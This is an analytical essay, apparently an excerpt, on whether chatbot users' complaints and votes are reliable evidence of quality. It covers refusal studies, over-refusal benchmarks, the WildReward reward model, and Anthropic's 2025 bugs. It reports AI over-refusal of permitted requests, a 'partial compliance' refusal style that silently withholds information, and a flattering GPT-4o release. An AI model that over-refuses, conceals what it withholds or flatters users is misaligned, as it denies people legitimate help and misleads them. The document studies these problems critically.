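If the voter expects the same from both models, E₁ − E₂ is zero and the second term disappears. Someone who expects too much of all chatbots will judge both answers harshly, which leaves the comparison fair. Expectations about a particular model can still affect the vote if the voter recognizes its style.

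Software can often tell which model wrote a text. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained detectors to pick out a chosen model's anonymous answers, which is harder when models write alike. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), language models attributed writing to its source from cues such as spaced dashes, recurring motifs and the default names given to invented people. But Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly attributed 88% of texts by Kimi K2, a Chinese model, to Claude, and Gemini 4 Argon did so for 93%. A voter who made the same mistake would apply Claude's reputation to Kimi's answer.

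It is less clear whether people can identify which model wrote a response. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked frequent users of language models to tell AI articles from human ones. The majority vote of five such readers was wrong on 1 of 300 articles. But in *TURING*, by Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 214 participants were right only about 59% of the time. Neither study asked people to name the model, as a biased voter would need to do.

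A rough calculation shows how much recognition might matter. Suppose two models are equally good, 10% of voters recognize one of them, and those voters choose it 70% of the time because of its name. Its win rate rises from 50% to 52%, or about 14 points on the Elo scale used for chess ratings. That could reorder closely matched models, but expectations would still matter less than the models themselves.

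Hiding models' names also doesn't remove style preferences. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight language models rank answers to medical questions, and the models favored their own answers even when names were hidden. Showing the names reduced this bias by about 8%. The study tested LLM judges, but a person who likes cheerful answers with many headings could likewise keep choosing the same model without knowing which model it is.

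Most dissatisfied turns come from conversations that aren't blind. ChatGPT's users know which product they are using, and people came to WildChat for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So Morabito's warning applies better to chat logs and in-product ratings than to Arena votes. A live A/B test avoids much of the problem if users don't know which version they have, because both groups should then start with similar expectations.

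### Favorites by name and in blind tests

Blind rankings can differ a lot from brand preferences. In YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026), 33.7% of recent US users of generative AI named ChatGPT as the tool they most prefer using, 18.2% named Gemini, and 6.1% named Claude.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the US and UK instead compared pairs of anonymous models. Participants chose their own topics and exchanged at least three messages with both models at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first of 28 models. DeepSeek V3 ranked second, though it isn't among YouGov's five most preferred brands.

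Name recognition probably explains some of the contrast, but the studies also differ in their samples and dates. A preferred tool isn't necessarily the one with the best answers. People may choose ChatGPT because they already pay for it, or Copilot because their employer supplies it.

Voters in a smaller blind test also favored a less popular brand. In AI Blew My Mind's *We Blind-Tested ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini* (2026), Claude won four of eight rounds and ChatGPT won one. The 134 voters were readers of an AI newsletter, so the result is weak evidence of what the public prefers.

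The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 provides a closer comparison because many users had asked for a particular older model by name. They complained that GPT-5 was colder than GPT-4o, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o as an option. An anonymous developer then built a website where people could compare unlabeled responses from the two models. VentureBeat reports that a slight majority of those who posted their results had preferred GPT-5. These people may not be typical, and nobody knows how many of them had complained.

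The developer also told both models to give short, unformatted answers, because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". This helped keep the test blind, but it also removed some of the expansive style that GPT-4o's admirers said they missed. Other complaints weren't about the quality of individual answers. Some users had lost a workflow built around an older model, and others suspected that ChatGPT was sending their questions to cheaper models, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. A user could therefore prefer GPT-5's answers in every round of the blind test and still have good reason to be unhappy with the change.

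## How users judge safety refusals

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed 49,938 blind comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found that safety refusals won 8% of their matchups, while ordinary answers won 36%. But we can't tell from a vote against a refusal whether the model should have refused.

### Refusals in Chatbot Arena

Pasch kept only conversations with a single prompt, because in longer ones users might clarify their request or try to get around a refusal. Voters picked one of the two responses or declared a tie. Pasch then sorted all 99,876 responses into five types. Two of the types are disclaimers, which mention a concern or a limit but still attempt the task.

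| Type | Example | Share | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | Names the capital of France | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Safety disclaimer | Discourages gambling, then gives a betting formula | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | Can't predict a football lineup for sure, then suggests one | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
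| Safety refusal | Declines to explain how to hack a computer | 2.66% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Technical refusal | Can't give the gold price without current data | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |

To label so many responses, Pasch searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "as an AI model", then hand-labeled 3,500 responses from the matching pairs. Pasch used most of these to train RoBERTa-Large, a small language model, to assign the labels. It chose the right type for 88% of the hand-labeled responses set aside for testing. A response that gave both safety and technical reasons counted as a safety refusal.

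The test set contained far more refusals than the Arena does, so the 88% doesn't show how many ordinary answers the classifier mistook for refusals in the full dataset. If those answers won at their usual 36%, they could make up at most about 22% of the supposed safety refusals, because a larger share would by itself push the group's win rate above 8%. Any such mistakes would also mean that real refusals did worse than the table shows.

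The gap between the 8% win rate for refusals and the 36% win rate for ordinary answers partly reflects the prompts. The 36% covers every kind of request, while the 8% covers only requests that made a model refuse. The other model often refuses those too, which makes a tie likely. When a safety refusal is compared with an ordinary answer to the same prompt, differences between prompts can't explain the result. Refusals win only 4% of these comparisons.

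The overall win rate can be misleading, as safety disclaimers show. They win only 27% of the time against ordinary answers, even though their overall win rate is higher, at 38% compared with 36%. Pasch suggests that their overall rate is high partly because they are often paired with outright refusals.

The 4% figure leaves out prompts that both models refused, which probably include the most clearly harmful ones. It might also partly reflect the refusing model being the weaker of the two. Pasch's regression controls for the models involved, the type of response the opponent gave, and the length of both responses. It estimates that a safety refusal lowers the win rate by 37.5 points and a technical refusal by 21.4 points. The first figure can exceed 36 because an ordinary answer to one of these prompts would often face a refusal, and so win more often than usual.

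Although each refusal is costly, refusals are rare. If every safety refusal had instead been an ordinary answer that won at the usual rate, the average model's win rate would have risen by:

2.66% × (36 − 8) ≈ 0.7 points

The regression's estimate gives a drop of about 1 point. Safety refusals make up only about 4% of losing responses in the dataset, which fits the low refusal rates that Liu and colleagues found in the public chat logs. The drop would be larger for a product whose users make sensitive requests more often. For example, a model that refused 20% of requests would lose 5.6 points at the same penalty.

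### Sensitive prompts and longer refusals

Pasch also ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's Moderation API, an automatic filter for harmful content. It flagged only 30% of them. The rest included lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals lost 43% of comparisons when the filter had flagged the prompt and 55% when it hadn't. They did best on prompts about illegal activity, where they won 15% and lost 34%.

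Pasch concludes that users accept refusals more readily when the request is clearly harmful. That may be true, but the competing model is also more likely to refuse such a request, and voters have little reason to prefer one refusal to another. Ties made up 51% of the comparisons for illegal activity and 38% for unflagged prompts. The paper doesn't compare flagged and unflagged prompts using only the cases where a refusal faced an ordinary answer, which would be a better test.

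Safety refusals won more often when they were longer or more similar to the user's prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher, and the same increase in similarity with a win rate 1.6 points higher. Pasch therefore advises developers to give reasons and alternatives instead of a stock apology. The advice is sensible, but the result for length may arise because models write longer refusals when users already expect them to decline. Even with the extra 9 points, a refusal would win less than half as often as an ordinary answer.

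### An experiment with refusal styles

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of wording directly by varying the style of refusal in an experiment with 480 people in the US. Each participant asked four chatbots two questions each, and was told to imagine a harmless motive for one question and a malicious motive for the other. For example, someone asking for classic jokes might be a humorist compiling a book or a person looking for material to offend certain groups.

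One group saw chatbots that answered the harmless user and refused the malicious one. For the other group, the chatbots did the reverse. Each participant met four styles of refusal once each:

- **Direct refusal** declines without giving a reason.
- **Explanation** declines and says why.
- **Redirection** declines but offers related information.
- **Partial compliance** gives general information that is deliberately vague, and never says that it is holding anything back.

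Participants rated every response from 1 to 7, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The table gives average satisfaction, calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Response | Harmless motive | Malicious motive |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Explanation | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points on average. Partial compliance lowered it by 1.41 points, a 59% smaller drop, and the increase in frustration was smaller by a similar proportion. Giving a reason for the refusal helped much less, as satisfaction still fell by 2.68 points.

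The style of a response accounted for 21.9% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found it, while the user's motive accounted for 0.04%. Participants imagining a malicious motive rated a full answer as more appropriate than a direct refusal.

People with a harmless motive disliked direct refusals somewhat more than people with a malicious one. Zheng and colleagues report the opposite, based on separate coefficients for the response, the motive and whether the two matched. But in their design, the response and the motive together determine whether they match, so the separate coefficients have no clear meaning. Adding them up gives the averages in the table.

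The experiment provides little evidence about how users judge refusals of plainly dangerous requests. The chatbots had no information about the user's motive, and the questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", were harmless as worded. The researchers also screened every answer for harmful content, so a refusal withheld nothing dangerous, even from a participant playing a malicious user. Participants may not have stayed in role, either. Someone who asks how to break into an ex-partner's email might react differently to a refusal.

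Users may also like partial compliance in part because they don't notice that the answer is deliberately vague, which gives them less reason to object. Participants rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that included an explanation. A company that chose its refusal style by counting complaints could end up with the one users are least likely to recognize as a refusal.

### Refusals in mental-health conversations

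People's preferred style of refusal can change as they gain experience with a chatbot. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who use language models for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One user had come to prefer blunt refusals. This person said that gentle redirections seemed kinder to newcomers but worked as "camouflage" that made it hard to know when a safety rule had taken effect. The same user liked that the companion app Replika said it was still learning to talk about a topic, because this put the fault with the app.

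The survey asked people to rate the psychological impact of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Professionals gave an average rating of 4.07 and users 3.64, a difference that could be due to chance. Across both groups, the average rating was 4.07 for long-term impact and 3.49 for short-term impact. Many of the scenarios came from news stories and Reddit posts about bad experiences, so the averages don't describe typical refusals. The difference between short-term and long-term ratings still matters when interpreting chat logs, because a user's next message records only the immediate reaction.

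One interviewee felt angry and sad, as if losing a friend, when ChatGPT stopped discussing a subject, but later decided that it had been right to recommend professional help and wished they had listened sooner. Another user had only mentioned that a single drink was more tiring than it used to be, and felt unsupported and watched when the chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice. A dissatisfaction detector could have marked both conversations the same way, although the first refusal was probably justified and the second was almost certainly an over-refusal.

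### Telling justified refusals from over-refusals

Pasch's figures allow a rough estimate of how much a user's displeasure reveals. Suppose that policy allowed every prompt the moderation filter left unflagged and prohibited every prompt it flagged. Over-refusals would then make up 70% of the safety refusals. Among the refusals that lost their comparison, the share would be:

(1,859 × 0.55) / (1,859 × 0.55 + 796 × 0.43) ≈ 75%

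A user's vote against a refusal therefore raises the chance that it was an over-refusal only from 70% to 75%. A developer who assumed that every refusal users voted against was a mistake would be right 75% of the time, but mainly because over-refusals were already so common. If only 20% of refusals were over-refusals and users reacted in the same way, the developer would be right only about 25% of the time.

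Over-refusal tests avoid this problem because their designers decide before testing which prompts a model should answer. One of the first, XSTest, uses 250 handwritten safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Such a prompt might ask how to kill a frozen computer program. A model could pass this kind of test by never refusing, so testers also need prompts that a model should refuse.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests 19 models on matched sets of prompts about protein design. Each set has three versions of the same task that differ only in the target protein. Written rules assign each version a risk level. A human protein with no safety flags is benign, one from a serious pathogen is borderline, and one from an organism on the US government's list of the most tightly controlled agents is dual-use, meaning the research could also help someone cause harm. The benchmark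 also includes 15 prompts that any model should refuse, but three of the models failed to refuse them.

Refusal rates on the main prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, but the rate alone doesn't show whether a model refuses the right things. The researchers therefore also calculated Youden's J, a measure of how well a test separates two groups. Comparing the dual-use and benign prompts, it is:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

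A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, though it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use prompts.

These rules are much clearer than a user's mood, but they aren't any developer's policy. Plenty of legitimate research involves dual-use proteins, so a developer might reasonably allow some requests about them. Counting only refusals also misses milder forms of caution. In one comparison, half of the 18 models often hedged on dual-use prompts but still helped.

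Test results differ on whether safer models refuse more harmless requests. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful prompts also refused more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.836. The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no relationship across 72 models between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing benign ones. On average, the models refused 11.9% of benign instructions, and 44 of them refused less than 10%.

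The choice of prompts probably explains much of this disagreement. Models in *SSP-Bench* wrongly refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities. SSP-Bench results also had a weak negative correlation with XSTest results, so a model that does well on one test may do badly on the other.

Reported refusal rates for a single model can differ widely. For Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, Anthropic's system card reports very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, however, the outside tester Vals AI reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, and the evaluators behind another outside test, Agents' Last Exam, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.

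Anthropic's product includes filters that pass some sensitive requests to an older model. The company said at launch that these filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. A biologist could therefore trigger them repeatedly even if most users never did.

### When users are right to object

A defender of complaints as evidence could argue that over-refusals happen and that the users who meet them are well placed to notice. A biologist knows that a question is routine, while a filter may react to a single word. Pasch's 70% figure supports this view, although the moderation filter can miss requests that a policy prohibits.

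Developers also rely on such complaints. In a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic acknowledged that its filters were catching harmless requests and asked users to report mistakes with a thumbs-down or an appeal. These reports are useful if someone then checks the request against the policy. Anthropic reported fewer false alarms for the later Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 at launch, but said it would keep blocking some benign uses as a precaution. A company may consider those blocks justified for safety, but users who complain about them are still right that their requests were harmless.

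Users can also be right to object to a refusal's wording when the model was right to refuse. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and examined how they refused. In 70% of refusals, the model justified refusing by saying the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. It cited its own rules in only 6% and gave no reason in 23%. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of refusals, but by early 2026 the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%.

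Moral criticism may be appropriate when someone asks for help with a violent crime, but it is harder to defend when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. About 40% of refusals in that category described the request as wrong, although Li and colleagues point out that clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. They didn't measure how users reacted, but a person in distress who objects to a lecture has identified a fault in the response, even if the model was right to withhold the information.

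This might also help explain why Arena voters disliked safety refusals more than technical ones. Voters may have felt judged, or they may have thought the model could have answered and chose not to. We can't tell these reasons apart from the votes alone.

### How LLM judges rate refusals

LLM judges choose safety refusals more often than users do. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena comparisons as users. Safety refusals won 31% of the time with GPT-4o, 27% with Llama and 8% with users.

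Part of this increase comes from the judges declaring far fewer ties than users did, not from leniency. Users called a tie in 41% of comparisons involving a safety refusal, and GPT-4o in 19%. If GPT-4o had agreed with every user who chose a winner and split the extra 22% of comparisons evenly between refusals and the competing responses, refusals would have won 19% of all comparisons. The table compares refusals' actual win rates under the judges with this benchmark.

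| Response | Users | GPT-4o, ties split evenly | GPT-4o, actual | Llama, ties split evenly | Llama, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 47% | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| Safety refusal | 8% | 19% | 31% | 21% | 27% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 28.5% | 27% | 31% | 24% |

For ordinary answers, the benchmark almost exactly matches the judges' decisions. Safety refusals beat it by 12 points with GPT-4o and 6 with Llama, while technical refusals did no better than the benchmark with GPT-4o and worse with Llama. So both judges were lenient toward safety refusals in particular, though less than the raw win rates suggest. Pasch's regressions also suggest this leniency. A safety refusal lowered the win rate by 32 points with users, 23 with Llama and 12 with GPT-4o.

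Pasch suggests that the judges favor these refusals because developers trained them to prioritize caution, but doesn't test this or claim that either the judges or the users are right. The judges' scores could correct for users' displeasure at justified refusals, or they could hide a fault by rewarding over-refusals, and the results don't show which. Newer judges may also behave differently.

Zheng and colleagues tested five reward models, along with GPT-4o as a judge, on the different styles of refusal. When the prompt included a malicious motive, several gave their highest score to a direct refusal, the style that participants liked least. Partial compliance, which participants preferred to any other style of refusal, often ranked last among the refusal styles. The reward models' rankings also differed from one another. On a set of prompts that looked harmful, two of the reward models ranked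 a full answer first whatever the user's motive.

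## A reward model trained on complaints about refusals

Some users complain about justified refusals, so a reward model trained on complaints can learn to penalize those refusals. Peng and colleagues measured this effect while building WildReward, a reward model trained on follow-up messages in WildChat. They added a step to correct the labels on justified refusals. This step changed only about 572 of 186,000 labels, but without it, the smaller version of the model usually preferred a harmful answer to a refusal.

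### From messages to labels

The team started from WildChat-4.8M, a larger release of the log, and kept only English and Chinese conversations. They used written rules to remove requests that involved images, needed tools such as web search or depended on a missing document. They also removed prompts of fewer than five words and responses of fewer than ten. These length limits would exclude a prompt such as "Ruleta Casino" and a curt refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

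The team then had gpt-oss-120b read each follow-up, along with the previous prompt and response, and choose one of five levels of satisfaction.

| Level | Example from the labeling instructions | Value in training |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rejection | "You didn't answer my question." | 1 |
| Error correction | "I asked for Python, not C++." | 2 |
| Neutral or ambiguous | "Okay, next question." | Dropped |
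| Positive engagement | "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | 3 |
| Explicit satisfaction | "Thanks, this solves it." | 4 |

The team labeled examples neutral by default when the evidence was weak. It then relabeled neutral examples as positive if the same user had reacted well to a similar request within two turns, which added about 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. The team dropped the remaining neutral examples, which left 186,000 examples, roughly 130,000 of them negative.

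Some of the labels used to train WildReward reflect gpt-oss-120b's opinion of the response rather than the user's reaction. When a follow-up was unclear, the instructions let gpt-oss-120b mark a very good response as positive and a poor one as rejected. The paper doesn't report how many labels came from this rule.

### Turning the labels into a score

WildReward reads the earlier conversation, the prompt and the response, but not the user's follow-up, because it has to predict the reaction. Write x for this input and y for the label, from 1 to 4. Training minimises

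L = −Σₖ₌₁³ [ 1(y > k) · log P(y > k | x) + (1 − 1(y > k)) · log(1 − P(y > k | x)) ]

where 1(y > k) equals 1 if the label is above k and 0 if it isn't.

In effect, the model makes three yes-or-no predictions: whether the reaction was better than a rejection, better than a correction, and better than engagement. The loss is much higher for a confident wrong prediction than for a hesitant one. If a response drew a correction (y = 2), the correct predictions are yes, no and no, and "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 would give a loss of −(log 0.9 + log 0.6 + log 0.9), or about 0.72.

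This objective is ordinal, meaning that it uses the order of the levels without assuming that the steps between them are equal. The final score is the label the model expects on average:

R(x) = 1 + P(y > 1 | x) + P(y > 2 | x) + P(y > 3 | x)

In the example, that is 2.4. A refusal that users nearly always reject would score close to 1, even if the refusal was right.

### Checking complaints about refusals

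To correct for this, the team had gpt-oss-120b re-examine the responses with either of the two negative labels, showing it only the prompt and the response. If it judged that the assistant had refused a harmful or sensitive request, the team treated the complaint as unjustified and corrected the label. This changed about 0.3% of the dataset.

The team then retrained the 4-billion-parameter version without this check. The test was *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which pairs a better and a worse response to each prompt. A reward model is right if it scores the better response higher, so guessing would be right half the time.

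Two groups of prompts concern refusals. For 284 harmful prompts, the better response is a refusal and the worse one is a harmful answer from an uncensored model. For 157 XSTest prompts that look alarming but are harmless, the better response is a helpful answer and the worse one is a refusal.

| Version of WildReward-4B | Chat | Math | Code | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
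| Full data | 79.3% | 75.6% | 65.8% | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the refusal check | 80.0% | 74.6% | 64.8% | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the recovered positives | 77.3% | 73.6% | 65.5% | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 77.0% | 74.5% | 64.8% | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the check, the model scored the refusal higher for only 28.5% of harmful prompts, far worse than guessing. Its accuracy on the harmless prompts was 97.0%, largely because it gave refusals low scores in general, and a refusal is always the wrong choice there.

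The check raised the average of the two scores from 62.8% to 81.2%. But the corrected model preferred a refusal to a helpful answer for 28% of harmless prompts, up from 3%. The paper discusses the gain on harmful prompts but not this loss.

A rough calculation suggests that the model mostly learned to rate refusals higher in general, rather than to recognise harmful requests. Suppose the difference in reward between a refusal and an answer follows a normal distribution with the same spread for harmful and harmless prompts. A developer could then add a fixed bonus to every refusal in the unchecked model until it also chose refusals for 28% of harmless prompts. That alone would raise its score on harmful prompts to about 77%. On this assumption, rating all refusals higher accounts for about 48 of the 62 points gained, and better recognition accounts for the rest.

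The size of the effect is also uncertain. Leaving out the recovered positives, which the team selected without regard to refusals, lowered the should-refuse score by 22 points. Without those examples, the refusal check added 29 points instead of 62. The paper gives one result per version, so it's hard to tell how much scores would vary between training runs.

The paper also describes the version without the check both as leaving out the corresponding data and as keeping the negative labels. If the 572 examples were missing, the model must have learned from other examples to give refusals low scores.

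### Why so few labels mattered

The 572 labels are a tiny share of the dataset, but they could be a large share of its evidence about justified refusals, because few users thank an assistant for refusing. Even in Chatbot Arena, where voters had no stake in a particular product, safety refusals won just 4% of comparisons with ordinary answers. A few hundred complaints can therefore train a reward model to give refusals low scores while barely affecting how it scores answers to algebra problems.

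An overall score can hide this. Accuracy on chat, math and code together, weighted by number of prompts, was 73.6% with the check and 72.9% without it. Accuracy on the whole test fell from 77.0% to 66.2%, but only because a third of its prompts concern safety. If harmful prompts made up 1% of a test, a fall of 61.9 points on them would lower the overall score by only 0.6 points, which a developer might dismiss as chance.

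A single safety score can hide the problem too. Without the check, the model did 61.9 points worse on harmful prompts and 25 points better on harmless ones. In a test with about five harmless prompts for every two harmful ones, these changes would almost exactly cancel out. So developers need separate scores for prompts a model should refuse and prompts it should answer, even if both are rare in ordinary use.

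### What the check leaves in

The check replaces the user's judgment of whether a refusal was correct with gpt-oss-120b's. Its instructions list self-harm and sexual content among the harmful or sensitive topics, so a developer whose policy allows adult fiction would get labels that suit a stricter policy. A refusal to help someone support a friend who self-harms could also count as correct. Because the checker isn't given the earlier conversation, it may also misjudge a request such as "Now write the next part."

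It only re-examines complaints, so unsafe answers that users praised, like those Liu, Zhang and Choi found, keep their high labels.

Complaints caused by unfounded expectations can also remain, because the rules for images, tools and documents remove many impossible requests but may miss others. Suppose a user asks a text-only chatbot for a reminder tomorrow morning and complains when it replies, "I am unable to set reminders." Because the request is harmless, the checker's instructions would class this honest technical refusal as a false refusal, and the complaint would keep its negative label. If the chatbot had instead promised a reminder it couldn't send, the user might have thanked it, giving the false answer the highest label.

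The team's quality check was too small to settle these questions. They read 100 examples and found little noise, but a random sample of that size would have only about a one-in-four chance of containing any of the labels that the refusal check changed.

A more careful check suggests that other confounds are much more common. For a separate test, two authors read about 1,000 cases, half of them complaints, and removed complaints that reflected personal preference instead of a poor response. This left 948 cases, so they removed roughly one complaint in ten. If the training data has a similar proportion, it contains about 13,000 such complaints, more than 20 times the number of refusal labels the team corrected. The estimate is rough because the figure of 1,000 is approximate.

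### Is filtered feedback useful?

Despite these faults, the labels were good enough to train a competitive reward model. The table compares the 8-billion-parameter version with the best result on each test from eight other reward models. Most of those models learned from pairs of responses that people had ranked.

| Test | WildReward-8B | Best of the other eight |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |
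| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5% | 92.2% |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6% | 64.4% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |

WildReward leads on two of the seven. Its largest lead is on RM-Bench's hard comparisons, where the wrong response is longer or better formatted than the right one. Peng and colleagues suggest this is because users complain about long answers that are wrong. But part of the advantage might come from Qwen3, the newer language model they built WildReward on. Training Qwen3 on conventional preference pairs as well would make the comparison fairer.

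The team then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each prompt, Llama wrote eight responses, WildReward picked the best and worst, and training made Llama favour the best. Its average score on six tests rose from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% when a conventional reward model made the picks. This supports the view that filtered feedback is useful. However, the tests cover math, knowledge, instruction following and open-ended requests, not refusals, so they can't show whether the trained model refuses too often or too rarely.

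Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on WildChat follow-ups without sorting them by cause, and their main benchmarks didn't include a refusal test either. They suggest giving the model written principles for interpreting feedback, but didn't test the idea.

### Other ways to filter feedback

Kongsilp used the WildReward labels to train a small model to label users' reactions, and found that it labeled "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. For a later version, a larger model relabeled some of the same reactions. Its labels matched the original ones on whether a reaction was positive or negative 81% of the time, and it labeled about half of the reactions unclear.

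Rare mistakes did great damage here too. In three of five runs, a shopping agent learned on its first night from one to three polite farewells that the second version of the reader had misclassified as success. Its test scores collapsed and never recovered. The third version first checks whether the message contains a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells as success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer real acceptances. This filter wouldn't solve the refusal problem, because an angry reply to a justified refusal also contains a clear verdict.

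*SkillEvo* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to sorting by cause. The system improves the written guidance that customer-support agents use at Tencent Cloud. It classifies each failure as a knowledge gap, a capability limit (such as a missing tool or permission) or an evaluation error, and revises the guidance only for knowledge gaps. The share of test cases solved rose from 30.0% to 81.8% over four rounds, but the study didn't test the system without the sorting, so it doesn't show how much the sorting contributed. The system also compares each failure with a human agent's solution, which a public chat log doesn't have.

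Another approach is to correct the feedback statistically. Users may like an answer without copying or sharing it, so the method in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how likely a user was to act on each response and uses this to infer what the user preferred. In tests with simulated feedback, it produced more accurate reward models. But if a user dislikes a justified refusal, even a perfect estimate of that preference would count against the refusal.

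*CleanRM* (2026) instead uses a small set of clean labels to estimate the errors in a large noisy set. Its success with refusals would depend on how developers choose the clean examples. A random sample of 1,000 from WildReward's data would include only about three of the labels that the refusal check changed, so developers would need to search for such cases.

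## Two product failures: one that users reported and one that they rewarded

In 2025 and again in 2026, users noticed that Anthropic's Claude had become worse while the company's own tests found nothing wrong. By contrast, users in an OpenAI trial liked a new version of GPT-4o that flattered people, so OpenAI released it to everyone in April 2025. The company withdrew it within days.

### Three bugs in August and September 2025

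Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run Claude. The models themselves hadn't changed.

| Bug | Effect | Models | Began | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for very long conversations | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 4 September, with the rollout complete by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or broken code | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 2 September |
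| Word-selection error | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 August | 4 to 12 September |

The routing error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

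Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so one person could get several poor answers in a row while a colleague got none. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong server. The error never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service, and it affected less than 0.0004% on Google's.

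The word-selection error was the hardest to reproduce. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one) and picks from the most likely ones. Anthropic used a fast approximate method to find those tokens, and it sometimes returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding this fault. Engineers removed the workaround on 26 August because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem. After that, the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, so when engineers retried a user's prompt and got a good answer, that didn't prove the user wrong.

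### Why the first complaints looked ordinary

Users began reporting worse answers in early August. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback and started investigating only after the reports became more frequent and persistent late in the month.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose 15% of normal answers and 40% of misrouted ones draw a dissatisfied turn, and let f be the share of requests that go to the wrong server. The overall dissatisfaction rate is then:

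D = 15% × (1 − f) + 40% × f

| Share of requests misrouted | Overall dissatisfaction rate | Share of dissatisfied turns that follow a misrouted request |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| 0.8% | 15.2% | 2% |
| 16% | 19.0% | 34% |

A company with millions of users can measure a rise of 0.2 points, but it can't easily tell what caused it. If requests that the assistant can't fulfill draw complaints 80% of the time, a 0.3-point increase in their share of all requests would produce the same rise. A 4-point rise is much harder to explain this way. Yet even in the worst hour, about two-thirds of the dissatisfied turns would have followed requests that went to the right server. The increase in complaints could reveal the bug even though most of the complaints weren't caused by it.

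The 15% and 40% are invented. Still, only one bug was active in early August, and it affected less than 1% of requests to a single model. Many of the earliest complaints were therefore probably about something else.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude "often recovers well from isolated mistakes", according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*. If a coding agent wrote a broken line, then noticed and fixed it, a benchmark would still count the task as solved, even though the user would have seen the mistake and waited for the fix.

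Privacy rules also limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read, especially when users hadn't submitted them as feedback. If someone typed "No, that's broken, try again" and carried on, engineers might never see the complaint. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When negative reports jumped on 29 August, nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic system.

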